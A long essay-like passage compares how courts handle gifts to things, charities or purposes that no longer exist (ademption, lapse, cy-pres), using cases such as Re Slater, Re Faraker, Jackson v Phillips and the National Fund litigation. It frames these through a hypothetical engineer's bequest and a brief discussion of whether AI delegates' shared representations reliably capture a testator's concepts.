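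Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they test different things. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. The correction for chance can also remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers in two networks. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge. Broad categories are less useful to a trustee, because any competent delegate would accept the woman in Belgrade and turn down the Norwegian. The hard cases depend on finer distinctions, where the evidence of agreement is weakest.

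Critics also doubt that the world causes the similarity. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, mostly about things that people find interesting, and models often learn from overlapping parts of the internet. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a similarity score of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 after it, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared data. The first score may partly reflect the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found, but it shows that models can score high without having learned anything. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends the idea of a shared reality, partly because models trained on very different collections of data still have structure in common, but it acknowledges that separating shared data from shared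 structure in the world is still an open question.

The objection is less serious than it looks for someone choosing an AI delegate. The delegate needs the concepts of one particular person, and if AI systems resemble each other because they all learned from human writing and photographs, there is reason to expect them to have some of those concepts. But most of that material dates from after 1985, and much of the material about Yugoslavia concerns the break-up. Two present-day models could therefore agree exactly about what "Yugoslav" means and both differ from what the engineer meant by it.

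Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that a copied register is. If a trustee asked three AI systems about the case of the student in Skopje and got the same answer from each, the trustee might in effect have consulted one source. Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the scientific models produced similar representations of structures very unlike those in their training data, but that these representations contained little information. When a case is new enough, AI delegates may likewise agree because none of them can tell it apart from other new cases.

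Agreement between models might also be real but useless to the people overseeing the delegate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two AI systems could independently arrive at the same distinction, one that humans have no adequate description for. If a delegate sorted applicants by such a distinction, a court could see which applicants the delegate had paid but would struggle to compare its rule with anything the engineer wrote.

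## Gifts of things, and gifts to institutions, that no longer exist

Judges usually have to decide a narrow question, such as whether an object or organisation named in a will still exists. They rarely have to translate the dead person's whole picture of the world. If a testator leaves a piano to a niece and then sells it, the niece gets nothing. Lawyers call this ademption, the failure of a gift of a specific thing because the thing is no longer in the estate at death. If a testator leaves £1,000 to a school that closes before the testator dies, the gift may lapse, meaning it fails because its recipient no longer exists. Property from a failed gift normally goes to whoever inherits the rest of the estate.

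English courts read descriptions of property and of recipients as of different dates. Under the Wills Act 1837, they normally read a description of property as if the testator had signed the will just before dying, so "my car" means the car the testator owned at death. They normally read the name of a recipient as of the day the testator actually signed. Someone who signed in 1985 and died in 2005 could therefore leave a car built in 2003 to a school that the court identifies from a 1985 directory.

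### Changed in name or form only

Reading the will as of the date of death doesn't help when the testator clearly meant one particular asset. In *Re Slater* (1907), a testator left the interest on money invested in the Lambeth Water Works Company. Before the testator died, the Metropolis Water Act 1902 transferred the businesses of London's water companies to a public Water Board, and the testator received Water Board stock in place of the old investment. Cozens-Hardy, the senior judge, asked "Where is the thing which is given?" He would accept a replacement only if it was substantially the same thing, changed merely in name and form. The Court of Appeal held that the gift had adeemed. According to the summary in *Estate of Tillmann* (1909), an American case, the reasons were that the Board had taken in other properties and had other sources of income, and that the exchange amounted to selling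 the old stock and buying new.

In *Re Clifford* (1912), a testator left 23 shares in a bank, which later changed its name and divided each share into four. The court gave the beneficiary 92 of the new shares because they were the same investment in the same company.

Neither testator had asked for the change. A Canadian lawyer's summary, *The Doctrine of Ademption By Conversion*, lists *Slater* among the cases where somebody else caused the change, and treats the line between form and substance as a question of fact. The court traces the asset's history, much as a causal theorist traces the history of a word, but stops at anything that looks like a sale. People can still disagree about what the substance was. Someone who saw the Lambeth investment as a steady income from supplying London's water might have said that the Water Board stock was the same thing under public management.

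An asset can also split. In *In re the Accounting of Brann* (1916), a New York testator had left thirty shares in a company, which later gave its shareholders separate shares in its subsidiaries. The thirty shares still existed, so strictly there was no ademption, but they had lost part of their value. The court applied *Slater* by analogy, and the beneficiary got the thirty shares but not the shares in the subsidiaries.

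### Asking what the testator wanted

The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt in whole or in part, gives more weight to what testators probably want. Under section 2-605, a gift of shares includes further shares the testator received because they owned the first ones, for example when a company splits its shares or merges with another. The beneficiary in *Clifford* would still get 92 shares. The beneficiary in *Slater* would probably get the Water Board stock, and the beneficiary in *Brann* would probably get the shares in the subsidiaries.

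Section 2-606 covers other property. If thieves take a violin that the testator has left to a niece, and the insurer hasn't paid by the time the testator dies, the niece gets the insurance money. Under the English test she would get nothing, because the estate holds a claim against the insurer instead of the violin. If the testator had bought a replacement violin, section 2-606 would give her that. If none of the section's specific rules applies, she can still receive the value of a gift that the testator disposed of by showing that the testator did not intend the gift to fail.

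That last provision requires evidence about a dead person's intentions, which the identity test avoids. The rules about shares and insurance don't need that evidence because they build in a guess about what most testators would want. An executor can apply them from a company's records or an insurer's letter.

English law may move in this direction. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed reviewing ademption where a company has changed the nature of a shareholding, according to Today's Wills and Probate. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) came with a draft Bill and left the government to decide whether to change the law.

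### The wrong name

A court has to work out which institution the testator meant before it asks whether that institution has survived. It can usually correct a misdescription, which is a wrong name for a real recipient. Marjorie Thompson's 2016 will divided the rest of her estate among 15 charities, and the court had to resolve questions about seven of them. WTLR's *Dryden v Young & ors* (2024) reports that each share was worth about £105,000. The will named a "Heavy Horses Preservation Society", which did not exist, so the judge read the name as meaning the Shire Horse Society.

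The "Society for the Preservation of English Countryside" was harder to identify, because two national bodies with "Protection of Rural England" in their names fitted it about equally well. Under Lewis's 1970 rule for ties, the name would have referred to nothing. The judge instead chose the one that was a company, because it was active when Thompson signed, while the other existed only on paper. This was the only evidence available, and he acknowledged that it was thin.

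Whether a court is dealing with a wrong name or an institution that no longer exists also depends on the date of signing. The Animal Defence Society Ltd was wound up in 1989, and its work passed to the Animal Defence Trust. Because Thompson signed long afterwards, the judge treated "Animal Defence Society" as a wrong name for the Trust. If she had signed in 1985, the name would have been correct, and the gift might have failed because the Society had since been wound up.

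### A gift to a body or to a purpose

Once the court has identified the charity the testator meant and found that it has closed, the result depends on whether the charity was incorporated, meaning it was a company or other body that the law treats as a person. Mr Justice Buckley explained why in *Re Vernon's Will Trusts*, decided in 1962. *Macintyre & Anor v Oliver & Ors* (Shuman, 2018) quotes his explanation at length.

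An unincorporated charity is a group of people working under a shared name. The group isn't a legal person, so it can't own the gift, and its members can't keep the money for themselves. The gift can take effect only if it is for the purpose the charity served. That purpose can continue after the people serving it have gone, and a court can appoint others to carry it out. But a company can own the money outright, so the court doesn't need to infer a purpose, even if the testator wanted to support the company's work.

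In *Re Finger's Will Trusts* (1972), the testatrix had divided most of her estate among a list of charities, two of which had closed before she died. The National Radium Commission was unincorporated, so Mr Justice Goff treated its share as a gift for its work, which was still going on. The National Council for Maternity and Child Welfare was a company, so the gift to it failed. He could redirect that share to a similar purpose only because he found that she had a general charitable intention, meaning a charitable aim wider than supporting that one institution. Without that finding, her relatives could have claimed the share. In *Re Stemson's Will Trusts* (1970), where an incorporated charity had closed and given its assets to another, the court found no such intention and the gift lapsed.

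*British Camelids Limited v Brooke Hospital for Animals & Ors* (McQuail, 2025) summarises the current English rules. A testator can override them by making clear that the gift depends on a particular body, or that a gift to a company is for a purpose rather than for the company itself.

| What happened before the death | Unincorporated charity | Charity that was a company |
|---|---|---|
| It changed its purposes | Gift is good, for the new purposes | Gift is good |
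| It closed and another body took over its work | Gift is good, for the work as now carried on | Gift fails unless there was a general charitable intention |
| It closed and nobody took over | Gift is good, and the court redirects it | Gift fails unless there was a general charitable intention |
| It went into liquidation but still legally existed | Does not arise in this form | Gift is good, though creditors may benefit |

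### Following the funds or the work

In *Re Faraker* (1912), a woman left money to a named charity for widows in Rotherhithe, London. Before she died, officials had combined it with other local charities. The Court of Appeal held that the charity survived within the larger one, which could claim the gift. The case summary *Re Faraker; Faraker v Durell* quotes Lord Justice Farwell, who called the means of running a charity "only machinery".

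The combined charity's purposes did not mention widows. It could help them, but Lord Justice Kennedy agreed only reluctantly, since its managers were "not bound to give one penny to a widow". *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* (1975), an article comparing these cases, points out that the judges in *Faraker* followed the old charity's funds to whatever they now supported, whereas Goff followed the old charity's purpose. The article prefers Goff's approach because it keeps the money closer to what the donor was supporting.

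After Britain set up the National Health Service (NHS) in 1948, the two approaches could lead to different recipients. In *Re Meyers* (1951), the court gave legacies for hospitals to the hospitals' new managers, because the donors were supporting the hospitals' work. In *Re Bagshaw* (1954), the court followed *Faraker* and gave a legacy for the Bakewell War Memorial Cottage Hospital to the charity behind it, although the hospital was still treating patients under state control. The charity's trustees had by then changed its purposes to include helping needy former soldiers. Before 1948, a donor could write "the hospital" without choosing between the charity and the hospital's work, but after the takeover the courts had to choose.

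The facts of *Vernon* were similar. A will signed in 1937 named the "Coventry Crippled Children's Guild", which Buckley took to mean a charitable company with a slightly longer name. The company dissolved in 1952, after the NHS had taken over its work. Buckley held that the gift was to the company but that the charity could outlive it, and he gave the money to the body continuing the work. The 1975 article questions this reasoning, because if the gift was to the company rather than to its purpose, the company's disappearance should have mattered. Goff also had doubts. Under the rules in the table, a gift to a dissolved company now normally fails.

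A local institution can be easier to trace than its legal history suggests. In *Macintyre*, nobody could find a Romsey Cottage Hospital, but the town had a Romsey Community Hospital. The court inferred from the name and location that the Community Hospital was the same institution or had taken over its work.

The same will left money to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London "so that it can be used" for its maternity ward, first to keep giving each new mother a card with a verse in memory of the testator's wife. The hospital now specialises in cancer and heart disease and has no maternity ward. Shuman held that "can" left the hospital free to choose how to use the money, so the gift survived, but the hospital did not have to provide the cards.

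### Charities that still "exist"

Candia Midworth, who bred llamas in Surrey, signed a will in 1994. If a friend died before her, the rest of her estate was to go to those of six named organisations "that exist at the date of my death". The friend did die first, and by the time Midworth died in 2022, three of the charities had passed their work to new companies and a wildlife sanctuary had closed. The llama charity, which was also administering the estate, argued that only it and an anti-vivisection group still existed, so each should take half. The estate was worth about £1.9 million, so half would have been up to £960,000, compared with about £320,000 for a sixth.

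McQuail rejected the argument because the defunct charities had all been unincorporated. The gifts were therefore for the charities' purposes, and "exist" had to mean that those purposes still existed. The three successors took their shares, and the sanctuary's share was to go to one or more of the other organisations in the case. As with Mullanphy's heirs, the party arguing that the old categories were empty had the most to gain from that conclusion.

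Similar words had led to the opposite result thirteen years earlier, in *Berry v IBS-STL (UK) Ltd* (2012). A woman's will left equal shares to whichever charities on a list were "in existence at the date of my death". One of them, a Bible society, had transferred its assets to a new company and registered the merger. By statute, a gift to the old charity would then normally pass to the new one. But Donaldson, the deputy judge, held that the will made no gift to the old society, because it no longer existed, so there was nothing to pass on. This literal reading also kept the remaining £214,000 from the creditors of the new company, which had become insolvent. The executors used a power in the will to choose other charities instead.

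McQuail distinguished the case because nobody in that case had argued that the gift was for a purpose. Parliament has since changed the statute. For gifts that take effect after 7 March 2024, the new charity takes whatever the old one would have received if it had still existed, provided the merger was registered first.

### The German Emperor's scholars

Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who founded the Rhodes Scholarships at Oxford, gave a role to an office that later disappeared. He amended his will in 1901 to provide five scholarships a year for students of German birth, hoping that friendship between Britain, Germany and the United States would make war impossible. The German Emperor was to nominate the students, and Rhodes allowed for a change of emperor but not for the end of the office.

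In 1916, during the First World War, Parliament revoked the German Rhodes scholarships, and the trustees used the money for students from the British Empire. The Emperor therefore had no scholars left to nominate when the monarchy fell in 1918. The trustees revived the scholarships in 1930, at two a year. A German selection committee chose the scholars, although the former Emperor was still alive in the Netherlands. The scholarships stopped again in 1939 and resumed in 1970.

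A charitable trust normally survives the loss of a trustee, unless the donor attached special importance to who the trustee was. By analogy, a court could have treated the Emperor as only a means of choosing students and put a committee in his place. Rhodes had a reason for trusting this particular emperor, who had made English compulsory in German schools. But Rhodes's stated aim was friendship between countries, which a committee could serve at least as well. Because Parliament had already intervened, no court had to decide the point.

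### Legal form and predictability

Few donors know whether a charity they support is a company, so it is odd that this should decide what happens to their money. Goff himself saw much to be said for the view that it should not affect what the gift means. Law Journals' *Phillips v RSPB & ors* (2012) describes a gift of about £65,000 to an owl sanctuary that had stopped operating after an undercover BBC report. According to the WLR Daily, the gift was valid because the company that ran the sanctuary was not dissolved until after the testatrix died. In *Dryden*, a gift to the Animal Health Trust was valid for a similar reason, but the money would go to the company's liquidators, or to the Crown if the company had since been dissolved, and it is hard to believe that Thompson would have wanted either.

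The 1975 article accepts that the distinction is artificial but argues that this shouldn't matter if the distinction saves a gift. That defends only the part of the rule that saves gifts, because under the other part gifts to dissolved companies fail.

A better defence is that the rule is predictable. An executor can apply it by looking up whether a charity was a company and when it closed, without having to guess what a dead donor cared about. Charities can also plan around the rule, and for years many have kept the old charity in existence as an empty "shell" after a merger so that it could receive legacies. Avoiding disputes also saves legal fees.

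The distinction between companies and other charities hasn't made outcomes much more predictable. Buckley and Goff took different views of dissolved companies within ten years, and Midworth's will ended up in court even though a solicitor drafted it. The 2024 rule on mergers seems better, because an executor can apply it by checking a register, and the money goes to the charity that took over the work, whether or not the old charity was a company. The American rules on shares have the same advantage. When a change is common enough for lawmakers to foresee, they can write a rule that is easy to apply and close to what most donors want.

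### The merged school

Under English law, the engineer's gift would not have lapsed, because the school still existed when the engineer died in 1985. The trustee owns the fund, and the school is only where the training happens. A court would therefore probably treat the school as machinery and let the university take its place, unless the engineer had made that particular school essential. A letter saying "I owe everything to that school" would be some evidence that it was essential, while a letter about the shortage of skilled workers would suggest it was not.

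After the merger, the trustee still has to decide where the money should go. If the trustee paid the university without restrictions, as in *Faraker*, the income might help to train dentists. The trustee could avoid this by paying only for technical courses, and McQuail considered similar restrictions for two of Midworth's charities. If the technical courses had moved to another college while the university kept the school's buildings and name, the trustee should probably pay that college, since the engineer specified a kind of training. Even then, the college could not use the income to teach whatever it liked, because the instruction to train telegraph operators, unlike the gift for the maternity ward, doesn't sound optional.

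The school's legal form would have mattered much more if the engineer had left money directly to the school and it had merged in 1984, after the engineer signed the will. If the school was an unincorporated charity, the university would normally have received its share because it had taken over the school's teaching. If the school was a company that had dissolved, the gift would have failed, and the engineer's relatives might have received the money, unless the court found a general charitable intention or a statute on mergers applied.

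## Charitable purposes that have become obsolete

If a technical school named in a will closes, a court can look for whoever now teaches its courses. A purpose that nobody needs any longer is harder to replace. The Roman jurist Modestinus advised on an early case in the third century. Someone had left money to a city for a yearly spectacle in the testator's memory, but the law did not allow that kind of spectacle there. Modestinus thought it would be unjust for the heirs to keep the money, and advised them and the city's leading men to find another, lawful way to commemorate the testator.

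English and American courts call the doctrine for replacing an obsolete charitable purpose cy-près. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez 2009) traces the name to a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A court has to decide whether the purpose has failed, whether the donor had a general charitable intention, which new purpose is close enough to the original, and who must approve the change.

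### From failure to a new purpose

English courts used to redirect a charitable gift only if its purpose was impossible or the fund had more money than the purpose needed, as Lewison (2023), in *Zedra v HM Attorney General*, recounts. Section 62 of the *Charities Act 2011* now allows a change in any of these circumstances:

- The trustees have fulfilled the purpose as far as they can, or cannot carry it out as the donor directed and in the spirit of the gift.
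- The purpose needs only part of the money.
- The money would be more effective if the trustees combined it with other funds for similar purposes.
- The donor defined the purpose by an area that has stopped being a unit, or by an area or class of people that has stopped being suitable or practical.
- Somebody else now meets the need, the purpose has stopped being charitable in law, or it is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money.

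The "spirit of the gift" means the donor's basic intention rather than the exact wording. The court considers both that intention and present social and economic conditions when deciding whether a purpose or a class of people is still suitable.

The provision for areas and classes fits the engineer's bequest closely, since Yugoslavia is no longer a unit. The trustee can ask for a change on the ground that the class has become impractical to administer, without first proving that "citizens of Yugoslavia" refers to nobody or choosing among its readings. The trustee also can't just keep paying the few middle-aged applicants who qualify on every reading, because section 61 requires trustees to seek a new use for the money when the case requires one.

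Many US states have adopted section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. The section applies when a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. Under the Utah Code's *Cy pres*, the trust then continues, the property does not go back to the settlor's family, and the court may direct it to uses "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". Lopez points out that this wording abandons the older standard of "as near as possible".

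In England, a general charitable intention, the wider aim that saved a gift in *Finger*, matters mainly when the purpose failed before the gift took effect, because money that has become charitable property normally stays charitable. American courts have traditionally required proof of this intention even when the purpose fails later. If the trustee can't prove it, the property usually goes to the settlor's estate, according to *Beyond Donor Intent*. Under the Uniform Trust Code, courts presume this intention unless someone shows otherwise.

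A donor can also name relatives to take the money if the purpose fails. In the version Maine enacted, such a clause overrides the court's power only if the property is returning to a living donor or the trust is less than 50 years old.

When an English court chooses the new purpose, section 67 requires it to consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purpose, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today. Lewison says that these have no fixed order of importance. Either the court or the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, can approve the change. Trustees can redirect the proceeds of a failed public appeal themselves, but they need the Commission's consent if the proceeds exceed £1,000. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* explains that in the United States, courts decide and the state's attorney general traditionally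 represents the public.

### Money for ending slavery

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to a board of trustees that included the leading abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. The trustees were to spend it on books, newspapers, lectures and other means of creating "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same board another $2,000 to benefit fugitive slaves. His executor asked the highest court in Massachusetts whether the gifts were valid. The judges heard arguments in 1863 and 1865, and were still considering the case when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. They heard further arguments in March 1866.

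Lawyers for some of Jackson's heirs argued that his aim had already been achieved. They said he had wanted "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them", and they were now free. They also objected to cy-près, calling it a royal power with a notorious history and no place in a republic. In one English case, a gift for reading Jewish law had gone to support a Christian chapel.

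Writing for the court in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, Gray (1867) rejected both arguments. He explained that the chapel case was an example of the Crown's separate power over illegal gifts, a power no Massachusetts court had. A court that redirected a valid trust was only carrying out the donor's intention as nearly as it could. Jackson's immediate purpose was the moral education of the public, and his ultimate object was to better the condition of Black Americans. Abolition had not fully achieved either. People would need a sentiment against oppression as long as some were selfish and cruel, and the freed slaves still needed help and schooling.

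Gray also noted that Jackson had set no end date and hoped the trustees would become a permanent organisation. Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's rights until they were equal to men's. That gift failed for a different reason. Gray held that trying to change the law was not a charitable purpose.

The heirs seem to have had the better argument about the $10,000 clause taken alone. Jackson wanted to create a sentiment that would end slavery, which doesn't fit well with a request for moral education that continues indefinitely. But the heirs' claim that he cared only about freeing people is hard to reconcile with his gift for fugitives, who had already escaped.

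The court asked one of its officers, John Codman, to prepare a plan. Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the role wanted to divide what was left of the $10,000 between the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a New York weekly, and the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools for freed people across the South. The other three wanted to give it all to the schools. Codman agreed with the three because he thought educating freed slaves was the aim closest to freeing them. He doubted that a newspaper with a circulation of 3,000 at most would do much for them. The court approved his plan but let the trustees decide when to hand over the money.

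Only $1,049.90 of the smaller gift remained. The trustees unanimously recommended spending it on poor people of African descent in and around Boston. The court agreed, and told them to give preference to those who had escaped from slavery.

The decision about the larger gift is uncomfortable. Jackson had chosen the trustees himself, made Phillips their president and told them to spend the money "without any responsibility to any one". He had also mentioned newspapers. Yet Phillips argued against Codman's plan in court and lost, so a delegate who knew the principal well can evidently be overruled by one who may never have met him. The court did have another reason for caution. The newspaper was largely devoted to demanding new laws and the impeachment of the US president, and the judges had just held that campaigning for new laws wasn't charitable.

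### Captives in Turkey and Barbary

Gray relied partly on what English courts had done with two older gifts for freeing slaves. In 1723 Thomas Betton left the rest of his estate to the Ironmongers' Company, a London guild, and forbade it to spend the income on anything except three purposes. Half was for redeeming British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, a quarter was for Church of England charity schools in and around London, and a quarter was for needy members of the Company and their widows and children. For about a century the Company found few slaves to redeem, so most of the income meant for redeeming them went unspent.

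In the 1830s Lord Brougham reversed an earlier ruling and held that the court could redirect the money for captives despite Betton's prohibition. Lord Langdale then approved a plan to add it to Betton's other two purposes. Lord Cottenham reversed that decision because Betton had limited those purposes to London but had not required the captives to be Londoners. He ordered that the money support charity schools throughout England and Wales, and the House of Lords agreed in 1844. By then the half for captives was worth £3,500 a year, according to Mealing in *The British Charity Commission and the Cy-pres Doctrine, 1853-94*.

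During the final appeal, Cottenham said that cy-près meant as near as possible to the object that had failed. Mealing also quotes him as saying that a new purpose might qualify even if it had "no trace of resemblance" to the old one, if nothing nearer could be found. These statements are consistent, since the nearest purpose can still be very different from the original. But they leave a court free to say it is following the donor when hardly anything of the original gift remains.

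The other gift came from Lady Mico, who in 1670 left £1,000 to redeem "poor slaves" in whatever way her executors thought convenient. By 1827 the fund had grown a hundredfold. The people bringing the case proposed using it to buy the freedom of slaves in the British colonies, but Parliament's abolition of slavery there took effect in 1834, before the court had approved a plan. The money went instead to schools for the freed slaves and their children.

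Cottenham had approved that plan too. He said he couldn't do the same with Betton's money because Betton had specified Turkey and Barbary, whereas Mico had not restricted which slaves she meant. As a result, Mico's money paid to teach freed slaves in the colonies, and Betton's paid to teach poor children in England and Wales. A child born to slaves in Jamaica was closer to Betton's purpose than a pupil in Leeds if he cared about slavery, but not if he cared about helping his own countrymen.

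### Near in which respect?

Any judgement about the nearest purpose depends on which feature of the gift one preserves. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% interest to young craftsmen. Borrowers had to be married and under 25, and to have served an apprenticeship in the city. Franklin planned for the funds to last 200 years, but apprenticeship declined as factories replaced workshops, and fewer people qualified. One could preserve the loans, the support for young craftspeople, or the aim of helping people start a business.

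Medical gifts can also become obsolete when doctors abandon a treatment. For example, a hypothetical donor in 1950 leaves money to buy iron lungs, the airtight machines that kept paralysed polio patients breathing. Hospitals later replaced iron lungs with ventilators that push air into the lungs, and vaccination made polio rare. The table gives possible new purposes for this fund and others, including Mullanphy's fund for travellers settling in the West.

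| Original gift | Keep the method | Keep the people | Keep the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's fund against slavery | An antislavery newspaper | Schools for freed slaves | A campaign against slavery abroad |
| Betton's fund for British captives | Ransoms for Britons held elsewhere | Schools for poor children in England and Wales | Schools for freed slaves in the colonies |
| Franklin's loans | Loans to young people in any occupation | Training for young craftspeople | Grants for starting a business |
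| Mullanphy's fund for travellers | Relief for anyone in need in St. Louis | Relief for poor travellers going anywhere | Help for new settlers in the West |
| Iron lungs | Modern ventilators | Care for people disabled by polio | Polio vaccination |
| The engineer's telegraph training | Lessons in Morse code | Any trade course for the same students | Courses in network engineering |

The courts in Jackson's and Betton's cases came closest to keeping the people each donor meant to help. Mullanphy's managers had moved towards keeping the method of help when they began, without a court's permission, to help anyone in need. None of the columns is always right, because a purpose can split into several, just as a description of people can.

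In 1873 an English judge refused to turn charities for imprisoned debtors into a school for convicts' children. He found that the donors had wanted to get people out of prison and back to earning a living, and he saw no sign that they had wanted to help children or pay for education.

The Court of Appeal was less strict eight years later, in the *Campden Charities* case. In 1643 Lady Campden had left money for land worth £10 a year, half to help the poorest people of Kensington and half to apprentice poor boys. Kensington was then a village, but by 1881 it was a wealthy part of London and the land brought in more than £2,000 a year. The Charity Commission wanted to spend the income on hospitals, scholarships and evening classes as well as on apprenticeships and relief for the poor.

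Some parishioners objected that plenty of poor people would still accept money in the old way, but the court approved the plan. Lord Justice James reasoned that limiting the fund to families who wanted apprenticeships would exclude most of the poor people Lady Campden had meant to help. He also said that when a court was deciding whether the Commission had the power to make a plan, one plan could not be more cy-près than another. Mealing thinks this amounted to translating "cy-près" as "near enough" instead of "as near as possible". Lewis likewise accepted "near enough" for scientific terms.

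The rest of the will can help show what the person cared about. In Betton's case the judges agreed that they could look at his other charitable gifts, and Gray used Jackson's gift for fugitives in this way. If the engineer's will also included a gift to a family in Skopje or to a museum of telegraphy, that would be some evidence of whether the engineer cared more about the people or the technology.

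A court can also limit the harm from a wrong choice by giving the original purpose first claim on the money. Elizabeth I founded a hospital for forty lepers. When leprosy had almost disappeared from England and the hospital had only three members left, Lord Eldon approved a plan to spend the income on a general infirmary that would give preference to any lepers who applied. If none came, the infirmary could use the money for other patients. The engineer's trustee could similarly fund courses in network engineering and give priority to former Yugoslav citizens.

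### A debt too large to repay

A purpose can become obsolete even though its words still refer to what they always did. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of Barings bank, anonymously gave about £500,000 to help pay off the United Kingdom's national debt. The trustees were to invest the money and let it grow until it was enough, alone or with other funds, to pay off the whole debt. Economists who gave evidence in the later litigation agreed that this was a reasonable hope at the time.

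The debt was then about £7.6 billion. By October 2021 it was £2,277.6 billion, while the National Fund, as Farrer's trust was called, had about £600 million, or 0.026% of the debt. The government was expected to borrow about another £183 billion that financial year, and the entire fund would have covered roughly 29 hours of that borrowing. In 2020 Mr Justice Zacaroli held in the High Court that Farrer's main purpose was to discharge the debt, not just reduce it, and that it had failed.

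The Attorney General proposed paying the fund towards the debt at once. The trustee company, Zedra, wanted to use it for charitable purposes of any kind throughout the United Kingdom. Zedra's lawyer called the Attorney General's plan "a futile, symbolic gesture", and the figures supported that description. An economist estimated that the payment would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to spend an extra £1.19 on each primary school pupil or to cut the main rate of sales tax from 20% to 19.9997%.

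Zacaroli (2022), in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, nevertheless chose debt reduction, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2023. He thought the need for an effective purpose favoured Zedra's plan but was outweighed by the spirit of the gift and closeness to the original purpose. Farrer had wanted to benefit the nation "by attempting to free it from debt". Zedra argued that he had wanted to benefit all its citizens and inspire generosity in others, but this description left out the debt. Lewison replied that a court must look for the spirit of the gift the donor made, not the spirit of another gift that the same motives might have inspired.

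Farrer's deed also supported the Attorney General's case. It allowed the trustee to use part of the fund to reduce the debt in a national emergency, so the court could elevate a secondary purpose that Farrer had written himself. He had always expected the fund to disappear eventually and leave the government to decide how to spend what it saved.

The judges disagreed about how to read one of Farrer's letters, which compared frequent gifts to the nation of historic sites and works of art with the rarer gifts that repay debt, which he called "a dull objective". Zacaroli thought Farrer was contrasting debt repayment with gifts to the nation, while Lewison thought he was contrasting dull gifts to the nation with eye-catching ones. On Lewison's reading, debt repayment was one of several ways of helping the country. Judges can therefore disagree about how broad a donor's aim was even when they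 have good records of what the donor wrote.

The courts in effect kept Farrer's method, paying money towards the national debt, but gave up his goal of eliminating it. Although the method was arguably the least valuable part of his gift, no plan could have achieved the goal, and Zedra's would have given up the method as well. GB News' *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* reported that the government would use the fund to cancel £607.4 million of its bonds on 9 January 2026. By then the debt was approaching £3 trillion, according to Protothema's *Britain*.

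### Waiting

Trustees can also keep the money and hope that the original purpose becomes possible. The National Fund had grown faster than the national debt, from about 0.007% of the debt in 1928 to 0.026% in 2020. If its share had kept growing at the same average rate, the fund would have matched the debt after about another 600 years. Zacaroli objected that waiting would leave the fund unspent indefinitely and benefit no one.

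Emmeline Cushing, who died in 1895, left her estate to found a Cushing Industrial Home, where Black children would learn practical skills. The estate came to $32,000, which wasn't enough, and nobody knew how long it would take to accumulate the rest. In the Massachusetts case *Grimke v. Attorney General*, Knowlton (1910) refused to make the trustees wait. He followed an almost identical case, in which the court had inferred that the donor meant her plan to go ahead soon after her death. He ordered a new plan in keeping with Cushing's wider aim of helping Black people, particularly by educating their children.

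That reason would not have worked against Farrer, who expected a long wait and had Parliament pass a law to allow it. In his case, the objection to waiting had to be based on the size of the debt. So a court needs to know both how likely the purpose is to become possible and how long the donor was willing to wait. Waiting can also make the mismatch worse. Betton's and Mico's funds grew while there was little to spend them on, so their original purposes could use a shrinking share of the money.

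### Whose intention is it?

Critics of cy-près say that courts invent the intentions they claim to follow. Lopez describes judges as trying to "divine" which charity the donor would have chosen, and finds similar cases decided in opposite ways. He argues that the Uniform Trust Code gives too much weight to the public interest. He wants courts to presume that donors cared only about the purpose they named, unless someone proves a wider aim.

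Some of the reasoning in *Grimke* supports his complaint. Cushing had forbidden her trustees to support any Roman Catholic institution, and Knowlton took this as a sign that she had considered that the money might go to an institution other than the Home. But she may simply have disliked Catholics. Her statement that the property was "for the use and benefit of colored people and none other" is much better evidence of a wider aim.

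Mealing gives a clearer example from 1859. A Mrs Ashton had left money for six almswomen in Dunstable, and the income had risen to £6,000 a year. The court decided she could never have intended so much for so few, and gave the surplus to a Church of England school. She had doubted there would be any surplus, so the judge was probably right that she hadn't planned for one, but that doesn't show she wanted a school. English judges of the period increasingly preferred education to regular payments to the poor, and one of them called such payments detrimental to the people who received them.

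Giving the money to relatives would also require guessing what the donor wanted. Gray pointed out that as time passes, charitable plans become more likely to fail and the heirs become more distant from the donor, who had chosen charity over family. Someone who left a fund for captives in 1723 probably did not want to enrich a stranger descended from a cousin a century later. Lopez's presumption seems more reasonable when a purpose fails early and the relatives are people the donor knew.

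Another reply is that courts no longer have to present every decision as the donor's. Under section 67, a judge can say openly that a new purpose is better suited to present conditions and explain how much weight that deserves. Lewison quotes a legal textbook for the view that this removes some of the "mental gymnastics" that the older rule required. Judges may still favour the causes they personally like, but an appeal court can see this more easily.

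### How the Charity Commission used its powers

Before Parliament set up the Charity Commission in 1853, trustees who wanted to change a charity's purpose usually had to apply to the Court of Chancery, at an average cost of about £50. Most of the trusts counted in 1850 had incomes below £30 a year. The Commission charged nothing. In 1860 Parliament gave it a share of the court's cy-près power. For charities with incomes of £50 a year or more, however, it could act only if a majority of the trustees applied.

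Over the next ten years the Commission made 3,056 orders under the new law, while Chancery received 90 charity applications and the county courts received eight. Mealing found that most of the Commission's orders transferred property or appointed and removed trustees, rather than rewriting trusts. The Commission could also propose larger changes for Parliament to enact. Only eighteen of those proposals succeeded in sixteen years, partly because local interests opposed them and nobody in Parliament had the job of defending them.

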